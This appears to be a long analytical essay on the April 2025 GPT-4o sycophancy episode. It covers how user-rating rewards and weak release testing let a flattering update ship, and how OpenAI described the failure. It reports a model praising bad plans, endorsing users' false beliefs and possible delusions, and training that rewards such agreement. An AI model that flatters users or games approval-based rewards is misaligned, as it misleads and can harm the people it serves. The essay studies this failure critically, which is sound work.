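In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. A tie was the most common result in all three datasets. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a true factual claim.

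The exceptions matter for ChatGPT. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to thumbs ratings, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. If users are right most of the time, replies that agree with them will usually deserve high ratings, and a reward model trained on such votes might learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

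### When training amplifies the preference

A mild preference in the data need not produce a mildly sycophantic model. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes the preference stronger. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that correct it. If *p* is the chance of an endorsing reply before training, then training changes that chance by

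*p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z*,

where *m₁* is the average of exp(*R*/*b*) over the endorsing replies, *m₀* is the average over the correcting ones, and *Z* is the average over all replies. Sycophancy increases when *m₁* is greater than *m₀*, and the increase is small if the model was already nearly certain to correct the user.

Because of the exponential, a few endorsing replies with exceptionally high rewards can dominate *m₁* once training is strong enough, even if the average endorsing reply earns less than the average correcting one. A reward signal that looks sound on typical replies can therefore still produce a sycophantic model.

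Stronger training also amplifies whichever tendency the rewards already favour. In the candle example, training harder by halving *b* to 0.05 reduces the chance of flattery from 14 to 3 per cent with the original signals, but raises it from 65 to 77 per cent after the three changes.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. Training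 a model on these scores would therefore have taught it to endorse the user's mistake on a large minority of prompts.

The paper also proposes a correction. During training, a detector checks whether a reply endorses a false belief, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward if it does. The authors prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

*λ = b × ln(m₁/m₀)*,

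or zero if that number is negative. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the rest of the model's trained behaviour least.

In the candle example, after all three changes, the penalty is 0.06, which equals flattery's lead. It lowers the chance of flattery from 65 per cent to 50, the figure before training, but not to the 14 per cent reached with the original signals. The method guarantees only that training does no harm, so a model that was sycophantic before training stays that way.

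Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but it remains untested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one. Users also often imply a belief without stating it, which makes agreement with false beliefs harder to detect, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The analysis covers only such agreement, whereas many of the complaints in April concerned praise. To penalise excessive praise of a poem, a detector would have to estimate how much praise the poem deserved.

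### The case against training on ratings

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the second post but thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, predicted that OpenAI's use of user feedback would inevitably cause more failures of this kind.

Shear argued that each stage of post-training can go wrong. At worst, supervised fine-tuning produces a model that copies the surface of good answers without their substance, and reinforcement learning produces one that finds a shortcut to its reward. The harm depends on the source of the reward. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may find technically correct answers that do not hold up, which Shear considered tolerable. But when the reward comes from users, he argued, the shortcut is to exploit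 their psychology, and the model will "try to hack our minds".

OpenAI's only defence of the ratings was a remark in its second post that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is reasonable, since a user who gives a thumbs-down may have found an invented quotation or a program that does not run, and OpenAI could hardly find all such faults by itself. But the remark does not address thumbs-up ratings, which were what Lowe objected to. Lambert drew the same contrast. He could see why a frustrated user would press thumbs-down but had long wondered who regularly pressed thumbs-up.

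Even a thumbs-down is ambiguous, because people also dislike correct answers. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom like being refused. Filtering the data helped only slightly, and they relied on a separate safety signal to compensate. OpenAI seems to have relied on its primary signal in much the same way. This works only while the other signal stays strong enough, and by OpenAI's own account, its primary signal was too weak in April.

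Lambert quotes a more specific diagnosis from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, especially if that person is the user. Someone who has just described a candle business has more of a stake in hearing that it will succeed than a stranger comparing the same two replies. Shapira and colleagues independently make the same conjecture, adding that users may reward a reply because they share the misconception it endorses. If so, developers could keep using human feedback but have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the replies. This would not work for thumbs ratings, which come from the users who wrote the prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly by comparing models trained on the same replies but with the two kinds of judge.

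Han and colleagues' results suggest that Shear's complete ban may be stricter than necessary. Their middle version gained hearts but lost 4 per cent in helpfulness, and they saw none of the repeated goodbyes. But the excess goodbyes were easy to notice because they were conspicuous and silly. If a model became slightly too encouraging about people's plans, the change would be much harder to catch by reading samples, and it would score as an improvement on the same ratings. OpenAI could also use ratings to select replies for human review, without using the ratings as a reward. A reviewer who saw a thumbs-down on the candid candle reply would then check the arithmetic and find that it was right.

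### Other explanations

The system prompt was blamed first, but OpenAI ruled out its best-known line, about matching the user's "vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months after the update, still quotes Aidan McLaughlin's statement blaming the prompt. It also quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Jang's remark fits the second post much better than McLaughlin's does.

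Memory is a stronger candidate, at least as a contributing cause, although OpenAI had no evidence that it had a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested the effect of personal details in a controlled experiment. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement, each for a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models, including a version of GPT-4o. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the details fitting the user.

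These profiles were synthetic and always relevant, unlike ChatGPT's memory. The study measured how a finished model responds to personal details, whereas OpenAI was explaining a change in training. Both the training change and stored memories could have contributed to the flattery in April. If so, two people using the same version of GPT-4o could have had noticeably different experiences, and tests without stored memories would have missed part of the problem.

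Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive, gave a different account of memory, in which the flattery was deliberate. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin recalled that the original plan was to let people see and edit the profile the chatbot had compiled of them. Users objected to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. Parakhin had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which upset him too.

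The Decoder presented this as the history of ChatGPT, and Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, called it "a shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider". But Willison (2025) labelled the same quotation "talking about Bing", the Microsoft search engine whose chatbot Parakhin had worked on. If Willison is right, the "we" in the story is Microsoft, and Parakhin saw users' dislike of frank profiles but not OpenAI's decisions. His remark about "this batch" may still have referred to ChatGPT, but if so, it was an outsider's inference. The story is still useful evidence about ratings, since users who reject an unflattering description of themselves would presumably also give it a thumbs-down.

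Others suspected a commercial motive. Romero (2025) concluded in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* that the flattery was partly intentional, because OpenAI wanted to keep its users, and that the mistake was making it so obvious. Goedecke thought sycophancy in general was largely deliberate and pointed to the competition for votes on public leaderboards. The 8.6-point gap in Chatbot Arena gives this some support, but it also means that agreeableness alone wins relatively few votes. Lambert, by contrast, blamed an error in training and evaluation. People who trained model behaviour at several companies had told him that they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked. Their word is not conclusive, but a commercial motive is not needed to explain what happened, because employees who sincerely wanted a more helpful model could have added the thumbs signal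 and got the same result.

The reward signal based on user ratings, introduced with the April update, could have made ChatGPT's sycophancy much worse but did not create it, because the March version was already sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

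### The comparison only OpenAI could make

To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with and without each of the three changes, eight combinations in all. Running all eight on the same prompts, with and without stored memories, would show the changes' separate and joint effects. OpenAI may already have some of the results, since it tests many adjustments independently before combining them. But its release process had no sycophancy test at the time, so it would have to run a new one on the old versions, if it kept them.

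OpenAI could use the ratings to check how often users gave a thumbs-up to replies that praised a weak plan, and a thumbs-down to replies that correctly criticised one. It could also check whether a small group of enthusiastic users had supplied most of the ratings. Georgetown Law also asked how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal measures compared with earlier models. It noted that by July 2025 the company had neither published the technical details of its fixes nor arranged for outsiders to verify them.

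If a version with only the thumbs signal turned out to be almost as sycophantic as the full update, Lowe and Shear would have a strong case that other developers should keep such ratings out of training. If that version was only slightly more sycophantic than its predecessor, the greater danger would be combining changes that a company has approved one at a time, and removing the thumbs signal would not prevent another failure.

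## How the release review let the update through

OpenAI used people's ratings to train the April update and relied on them again when deciding to release it. In its 2 May post, OpenAI described four kinds of checks it runs before a launch: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Only the hands-on testing raised doubts about the April update, and OpenAI released it anyway.

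### Offline evaluations

In an offline evaluation, staff run a model on a fixed set of prompts and score its replies before users see the model. OpenAI's prompts cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. For the April release, engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

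OpenAI wrote that the offline results for the April update "generally looked good", especially on tests of behaviour. But none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A test of personality might score replies for warmth, clarity and relevance, and the sycophantic reply to the candle entrepreneur would do well on all three.

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited this behaviour. It tells the model to act as a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". One sample exchange concerns a user's haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the vivid details counts as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Calling a business selling excrement on a stick "genius" clearly violated that standard.

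The rule requires the factual parts of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a tester could use it to check for sycophancy. The tester could submit the candle plan many times, sometimes as the user's own dream and sometimes as a stranger's proposal, and count how often the model warns about the $4,000 monthly loss. Fewer warnings when the plan is the user's own would indicate sycophancy. Georgetown Law points out that public test sets already existed, including a sycophancy evaluation Anthropic developed in 2022 and another from Sharma and colleagues.

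In February 2025, when OpenAI released an earlier edition of the Model Spec, it also shared early results on how well its models followed the document's principles. It was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to imitate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests had begun too. But none of this work was part of OpenAI's release process. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target for training and evaluation. OpenAI had trained its models to follow the document's guidance on sycophancy without checking whether each new version followed it more closely.

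Adler asked whether a sycophancy test would have stopped the release. That depends on the score required to pass. Requiring the update to be no more sycophantic than the March version would have set a low standard, but the April update might still have failed, given how quickly users noticed the difference. By July 2025 OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide when a version was ready.

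### Vibe checks

OpenAI informally calls its hands-on testing a "vibe check". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend significant time talking to each new version and judge whether its replies seem helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Spec. There is no fixed score, and OpenAI acknowledges "an element of judgment and taste". The sessions are meant to catch problems that the automated tests and user trials miss.

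In the April vibe check, some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, though, some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

Lambert considers such vague reports normal. He writes that odd versions are common in AI development, and that a tester may struggle to tell what is wrong with one, or whether anything is. Testers also lack an ordinary user's stake in the answer, so they may find enthusiasm slightly grating when the owner of a real candle business would find it persuasive.

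Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, suggested that experts may detect subtle changes better than benchmarks do, but doubted that their judgments are stable or show how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate varies from person to person and changes as they learn what models can do. OpenAI could partly check the testers' reliability by comparing their past reports with what happened after each launch, but it has published no such comparison.

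### Safety evaluations

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It checked whether potential frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had people deliberately try to make frontier models and risky new products fail, a practice called red teaming. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

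OpenAI did not publish the April update's safety results, but the update presumably passed the safety checks that OpenAI runs before releasing a version to users. Tests built around malicious users were poorly suited to sycophancy, where the user means no harm and is the person at risk. For example, a model that refuses every request for help making a weapon can still congratulate someone for stopping their medication.

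Hullman called it naive to separate personality from safety when there was already evidence that chatbots could persuade people of falsehoods. But Hullman also acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, since the effects of a change in tone are harder to foresee than those of specific dangerous information. OpenAI defended itself similarly, writing that personal advice had not been a primary focus and that far fewer people had sought it from ChatGPT a year earlier.

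Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger long before. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 employees argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot friends, and users often fell in love with these chatbots.

A Georgetown Law brief connects the April release to a wider retreat from safety work. It cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that five days later the company removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release. The brief does not show that either change affected this update. More testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to write a sycophancy test.

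### Small A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI said only that the small number of people who tried the April update seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

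OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs ratings, so the ratings were not an independent check on the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model benefits in both training and review. The side-by-side choices may have had the same problem. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's post of excerpts from a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Engineers kept relying on such signals for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

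Choosing among several candidates can make the problem worse. If they are about equally capable but differ in how much they flatter, and users mildly prefer flattery, the most flattering one will tend to win.

Daily return visits are also an ambiguous result, though they had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that heavy use is harmful, but it is a reason not to count every extra visit as a benefit.

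### How a comparison of single replies misleads

People can judge each reply honestly and still choose a model they will come to dislike. Suppose that praise adds 0.3 to a user's satisfaction the first time and 0.1 less each time after that. The numbers are invented. After *n* replies, the total effect is

*0.05n(7 − n)*.

| Reply | Effect of praise in this reply | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
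| 2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The benefit is gone by the seventh reply, and after the eighth the user is worse off than with no praise. A test that compares single replies covers only the first row, so it records a gain of 0.3.

Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, suspected something like this at the time. In a post that Nolan quotes, Piper called the update "a New Coke phenomenon", after the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then provoked a public backlash. Piper guessed that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. In its first post, OpenAI blamed an emphasis on short-term feedback, which fits this guess.

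The reported rise in daily returns is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A regular ChatGPT user could receive eight replies in a day. If most users tired of praise as quickly as in the example, they should have come back less often, and the A/B test should have detected the drop.

Perhaps people tire of praise much more slowly. If its effect fell by only 0.01 each time, the total would not return to zero until the 61st reply, and a short trial might end before then. OpenAI has not published how long the trial lasted. Or perhaps a minority found the flattery unbearable while many others enjoyed it or did not notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give some support for this when they describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's "most vocal users". In that case a longer trial might have produced the same favourable result, and OpenAI needed to test whether the praise was deserved, which it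 could not learn from users' satisfaction.

### Severe harm to a few people

An average can also rise while a few people suffer serious harm. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, for example, 9,993 might become happier by 0.1 points each, while seven have a crisis that lowers their satisfaction by 50 points each. The total gain is about 999 points and the total loss is 350, so average satisfaction rises by 0.065 points and the update passes.

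OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users. It estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Both estimates came after the withdrawal of the April update, and neither shows that ChatGPT caused the problem. But they indicate how few affected users a small trial would include. A trial of 10,000 users would include about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update increased that number by half, the trial would record 10 or 11, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

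The example also assumes that the seven losses appear in the data, but they might not. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT endorses may give the reply a thumbs-up and return the next day, and the A/B test would count both as successes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They do not attribute these cases specifically to the April update. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, so its other monitoring would probably have missed such cases too.

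### The decision to launch

In its account of the decision, OpenAI asked whether it should have held back a version with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". OpenAI did not name who approved the release, and Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but they do not say that he made the final decision.

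Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that the review produced hundreds of signals, nearly all of them favourable, and observed that researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. But he also quoted a rule from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

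Bezos's rule is too simple, because testers can be wrong as well. But the A/B test was a particularly poor way to settle this disagreement. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about seven of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a seven in 25, or 28 per cent, chance of being sycophantic. Now suppose that users prefer the new version in 90 per cent of the sycophantic cases and 60 per cent of the sound ones, whatever the testers thought. If the update also wins its A/B test, the chance rises to 37 per cent.

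These numbers are invented too, but the direction of the change depends only on sycophantic updates winning A/B tests with users more often than sound ones do. If that holds, a win strengthens the testers' warning, but OpenAI treated the win as a reason to set the warning aside.

### Conflicting accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI and the Times give different impressions of how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". The Times reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

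OpenAI had access to the testers' reports, the Slack messages and the people who made the decision. But it published its account a week after the release, while still investigating, and had an interest in making the warning seem vague. The Times relied on interviews with employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. If three people independently remembered a Slack channel, that would be good evidence that it existed. However, the employees were recalling events from up to seven months earlier, and by then "sycophancy" was the usual word for what had happened.

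Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's sentence might mean only that formal testing did not include a check for sycophancy, or that the testers' reports did not use the word, even if the same people were discussing it on Slack. The Slack channel could also have concerned GPT-4o more generally, since OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel just before the launch decision in their article, but they don't say when it was created.

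If the people who approved the release had by then read detailed complaints about excessive validation, they overruled a specific warning. Their mistake was more understandable if they had heard only that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's internal messages could settle which it was. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

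### The promised reforms

OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch. It would explicitly approve each new model's behaviour and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as possible grounds for refusal. It committed itself to stopping a release on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also promised several other changes:

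- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some versions would go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers could try them and give direct feedback before launch.
- OpenAI would check more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

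Willison called the new precautions sensible and was especially pleased about the release notes. Under the main promise, OpenAI could no longer dismiss a warning just for being subjective, which was its mistake in April. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who would decide, so a warning that a model seems "slightly off" might still not be enough to stop a release.

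Giving the testers an automatic veto would remove that uncertainty, but with the invented figures above, it would stop 18 sound updates as well as seven sycophantic ones out of every 100. Requiring the company to find out what is bothering the testers before it launches an update would be less disruptive. In April, staff could have run a few dozen weak business plans through the old and new versions and compared the replies, which would probably have taken less than a day.

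Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had no sycophancy test, but wanted tests for every goal in the Model Spec. Before the rollback, he had told Goldman that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A sycophancy test alone would catch a repeat of this failure but not, for instance, a model that had become too reluctant to express uncertainty. Even testing every goal in the Model Spec would miss faults that its writers had not thought of. Hullman compared the process to a game of whack-a-mole, because each new training signal could create problems anywhere in the model's behaviour and people keep finding new uses for it. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

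Georgetown Law mainly complained that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word. It asked who had been accountable for the release, what thresholds the model had to meet, and what internal reports of sycophancy existed. It also asked whether OpenAI had told affected users that they had received replies of a kind the company considered a safety concern. Neither of OpenAI's two public posts mentions contacting individual users. Judging whether OpenAI kept its promises would require examining its later releases.

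### The case for a lighter response

Turley and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, presented the episode more favourably on the company's podcast in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). They argued that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem, and that the company had noticed it early and taken it as seriously as it deserved. They described a policy of releasing models often, learning from how people use them and reversing whatever goes wrong. By this reasoning, a company that can withdraw an update within days does not need to get everything right beforehand, and long deliberation delays the feedback that might reveal a fault.

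Lambert, who estimated that the episode lasted about three and a half days, thought OpenAI had responded very well. He found it impressive, in some ways, that such failures were not more common. He also said the April update may have been a much better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, a review strict enough to block every version with such a flaw would also have withheld real improvements.

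The speed of the withdrawal is a good argument against months of extra testing before every update, but a weaker one against the reforms OpenAI promised, most of which would take little time. OpenAI had also already tested the April update on real users in an A/B test, and the result was misleading. It changed course because the flattery was so absurd that people complained publicly and in detail. The milder flattery of the March version had caused no such outcry, and OpenAI left that version in service until the April update replaced it.

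## How OpenAI described the failure

OpenAI's staff used three kinds of words to describe what had gone wrong with the April update. "Annoying" and "tone" describe how ChatGPT came across. "Disingenuous" and "honesty" are words people use to judge one another morally. "Signal", "weight" and "metrics" are engineering terms. Each kind suggests a different repair. A company can change an annoying manner or reset a badly weighted signal, but giving a dishonest adviser a more pleasant manner does not make the adviser honest.

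### Altman's posts

Altman's nine-word launch announcement, which Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduces, listed intelligence and personality as separate improvements. The two are not fully separate, since telling the candle entrepreneur about a $4,000 monthly loss requires both the arithmetic to find the loss and a readiness to mention it.

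Sam Altman's complaint that the model "glazes too much" was about quantity, which suggests that a little glazing would be fine. Two days later he called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". "Sycophant" is an accusation, but the "-y" softens it to a resemblance, and "annoying" describes the effect on the listener without accusing anyone of a wrong. Candour can be annoying too, and in the Model Spec OpenAI used the word for nearly the opposite fault, telling the model never to become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative" when it points out a conflict with the user's long-term goals.

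Altman gave no cause beyond "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". He promised "fixes", an engineer's word. As Nolan quotes the post, Altman ended by saying that OpenAI would share its "learnings" and that "it's been interesting". His reply about offering "multiple options" treated the problem as a matter of preference before OpenAI had published either of its explanations.

These quick posts on X could not be expected to diagnose the failure, but Altman used the same vocabulary in August 2025, when users were complaining that the new GPT-5 was cold. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*, he promised a personality that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". In the parenthesis, he conceded that some users had not found GPT-4o annoying. When the warmer version arrived, Search Engine Journal reported, he wrote that "the real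 solution" was still to let people customise ChatGPT's style much more.

Futurism objected that "annoying" was an inadequate description of sycophancy that had contributed to delusional spirals and breaks from reality. The objection is sound, because people in such a state may not find the sycophancy annoying.

### The post of 29 April

In its first post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". "Skewed" is a statistical term, and "overly supportive" implies that less support would have been right. "Disingenuous" means only pretending to be candid, which is a different sort of criticism because a reply's sincerity doesn't depend on how supportive it is.

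OpenAI applied the word "disingenuous" to the responses, not to the model, and offered no evidence that the model had registered a plan as bad while praising it. It would have been easier to defend the weaker claim that the replies read like considered opinions although training had favoured them for being liked. "Disingenuous" was the harshest word in either post, and OpenAI did not repeat it in the 2 May post.

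OpenAI gave an engineering cause for the failure, blaming short-term feedback. It also suggested that flattery was a good quality taken too far. The company had designed the default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful", and said each of these qualities could have "unintended side effects". Its description of the restored model as "more balanced" similarly treats good behaviour as a midpoint between too much support and too little. That may be true of how many exclamation marks a model uses, but it doesn't fit the candle plan, where the kind reply gives up neither warmth nor information.

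OpenAI first described the harm to users as discomfort, unease and distress. Users would notice these feelings, but someone delighted by unearned praise would report none of them. Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem went "beyond just being uncomfortable or unsettling".

OpenAI used all three vocabularies to describe its proposed remedies. It said it would refine its training and system prompts, build "guardrails to increase honesty and transparency", and let people choose from several default personalities.

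### Joanne Jang's answers on Reddit

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit at about the time of the first post. One user asked whether OpenAI was moving towards customisable personalities. In her answer, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, Jang described two projects. One was a default personality "palatable for all users", which she called "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". The other was a set of presets, each with a short description, so that users would not have to invent a personality or adjust "30 sliders on traits".

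Jang was responding to a question about customisation, so her answer is weak evidence of how she saw the fault itself, even though "palatable" is a word of taste and a menu is the natural remedy for differing tastes. She attributed the error to the developers' work when she said, in a remark quoted by Georgetown Law, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using people's feedback.

One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* reports that OpenAI said in public, in Reddit chats and in private that the sycophancy was a mistake, not an intentional attempt to manipulate users' feelings. The moral question here was about the company, and its denial of intent addressed whether it had been manipulative but not whether it had been careless.

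### The post of 2 May

OpenAI began its second post by saying that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that it "aimed to please the user". The word "more" implies that the earlier model was sycophantic too. "Aimed" attributes a purpose to the software, though later in the same sentence OpenAI says the effects "were not intended", meaning by the company. "Aimed to please" works as shorthand for what the reward did, and can be true even if nothing in the model wanted approval.

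Most of what follows is about engineering. Willison, who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails, but for "an AI personality bug". The comparison suits the account of training and review. It suits the fault itself less well, because there was no agreed way to tell when a personality had failed, as there usually is for a server.

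OpenAI also used engineering terms for human judgment. It called the testers' unease "subjective flags" and then "qualitative signals", and it called users' enjoyment "positive signals". Calling both "signals" makes the decision to launch look like a comparison of two measurements, in which thousands of ratings outweigh a few testers' unease. The company described its own values in similar language, writing that it places "a significant weight" on aligning models with people's welfare.

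The main exception is the passage on vibe checks, which rely on testers' "judgment and taste". The Decoder notes that OpenAI had earlier called its model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort", a phrase that also suggests craft. Taste in this sense, like an editor's ear for a false sentence, can be mistaken and improves with practice. It differs from a personal preference, such as the Model Spec's example of liking anchovy ice cream.

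OpenAI assigned responsibility most plainly to itself, calling the launch "the wrong call" and saying that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". That places responsibility with someone who can act on it. But OpenAI did not mention honesty in the post, and it used the word "deception" only in general lists of behaviour to test.

| Statement | Symptom | Cause | Remedy |
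|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's April posts | Manner: "glazes", "annoying" | None given | Engineering: "fixes". Manner: "multiple options" |
| OpenAI, 29 April | Moral: "disingenuous" | Engineering: "short-term feedback" | Engineering: training. Moral: "honesty". Manner: a choice of personalities |
| Jang on Reddit | — | Engineering, in kitchen terms: "bake in enough nuance" | Manner: "palatable", presets |
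| OpenAI, 2 May | Moral: "aimed to please" | Engineering: "reward signal" | Engineering: better tests. Judgment: testers' doubts can block a launch |

Both of OpenAI's posts described the symptom in words that could apply to a person, but explained the cause in technical terms. This is reasonable, because users read replies while engineers adjust rewards. But the posts don't explain how a test or a reward would detect that a reply was disingenuous. OpenAI's closest answer to that question was the Model Spec.

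### The sounding board and the sponge

OpenAI's rulebook classed sycophancy as a matter of honesty, under the heading "Be honest and transparent", while Altman was calling flattery a fault of personality. OpenAI justified the rule by writing that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Under the rule, the model may acknowledge or sympathise with the user's view on objective questions but should not change its own stance just to agree. On subjective questions, such as a request to critique someone's work, it should explain its reasoning and give constructive feedback.

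Here OpenAI contrasts "a firm sounding board" with "a sponge that doles out praise". A firm sounding board helps people hear how their ideas come across and doesn't give way under pressure. The sponge suggests uncritical acceptance, though the image is slightly muddled because sponges absorb things rather than dole them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported the same wording in the previous edition of the document, as a response to complaints that models were too agreeable.

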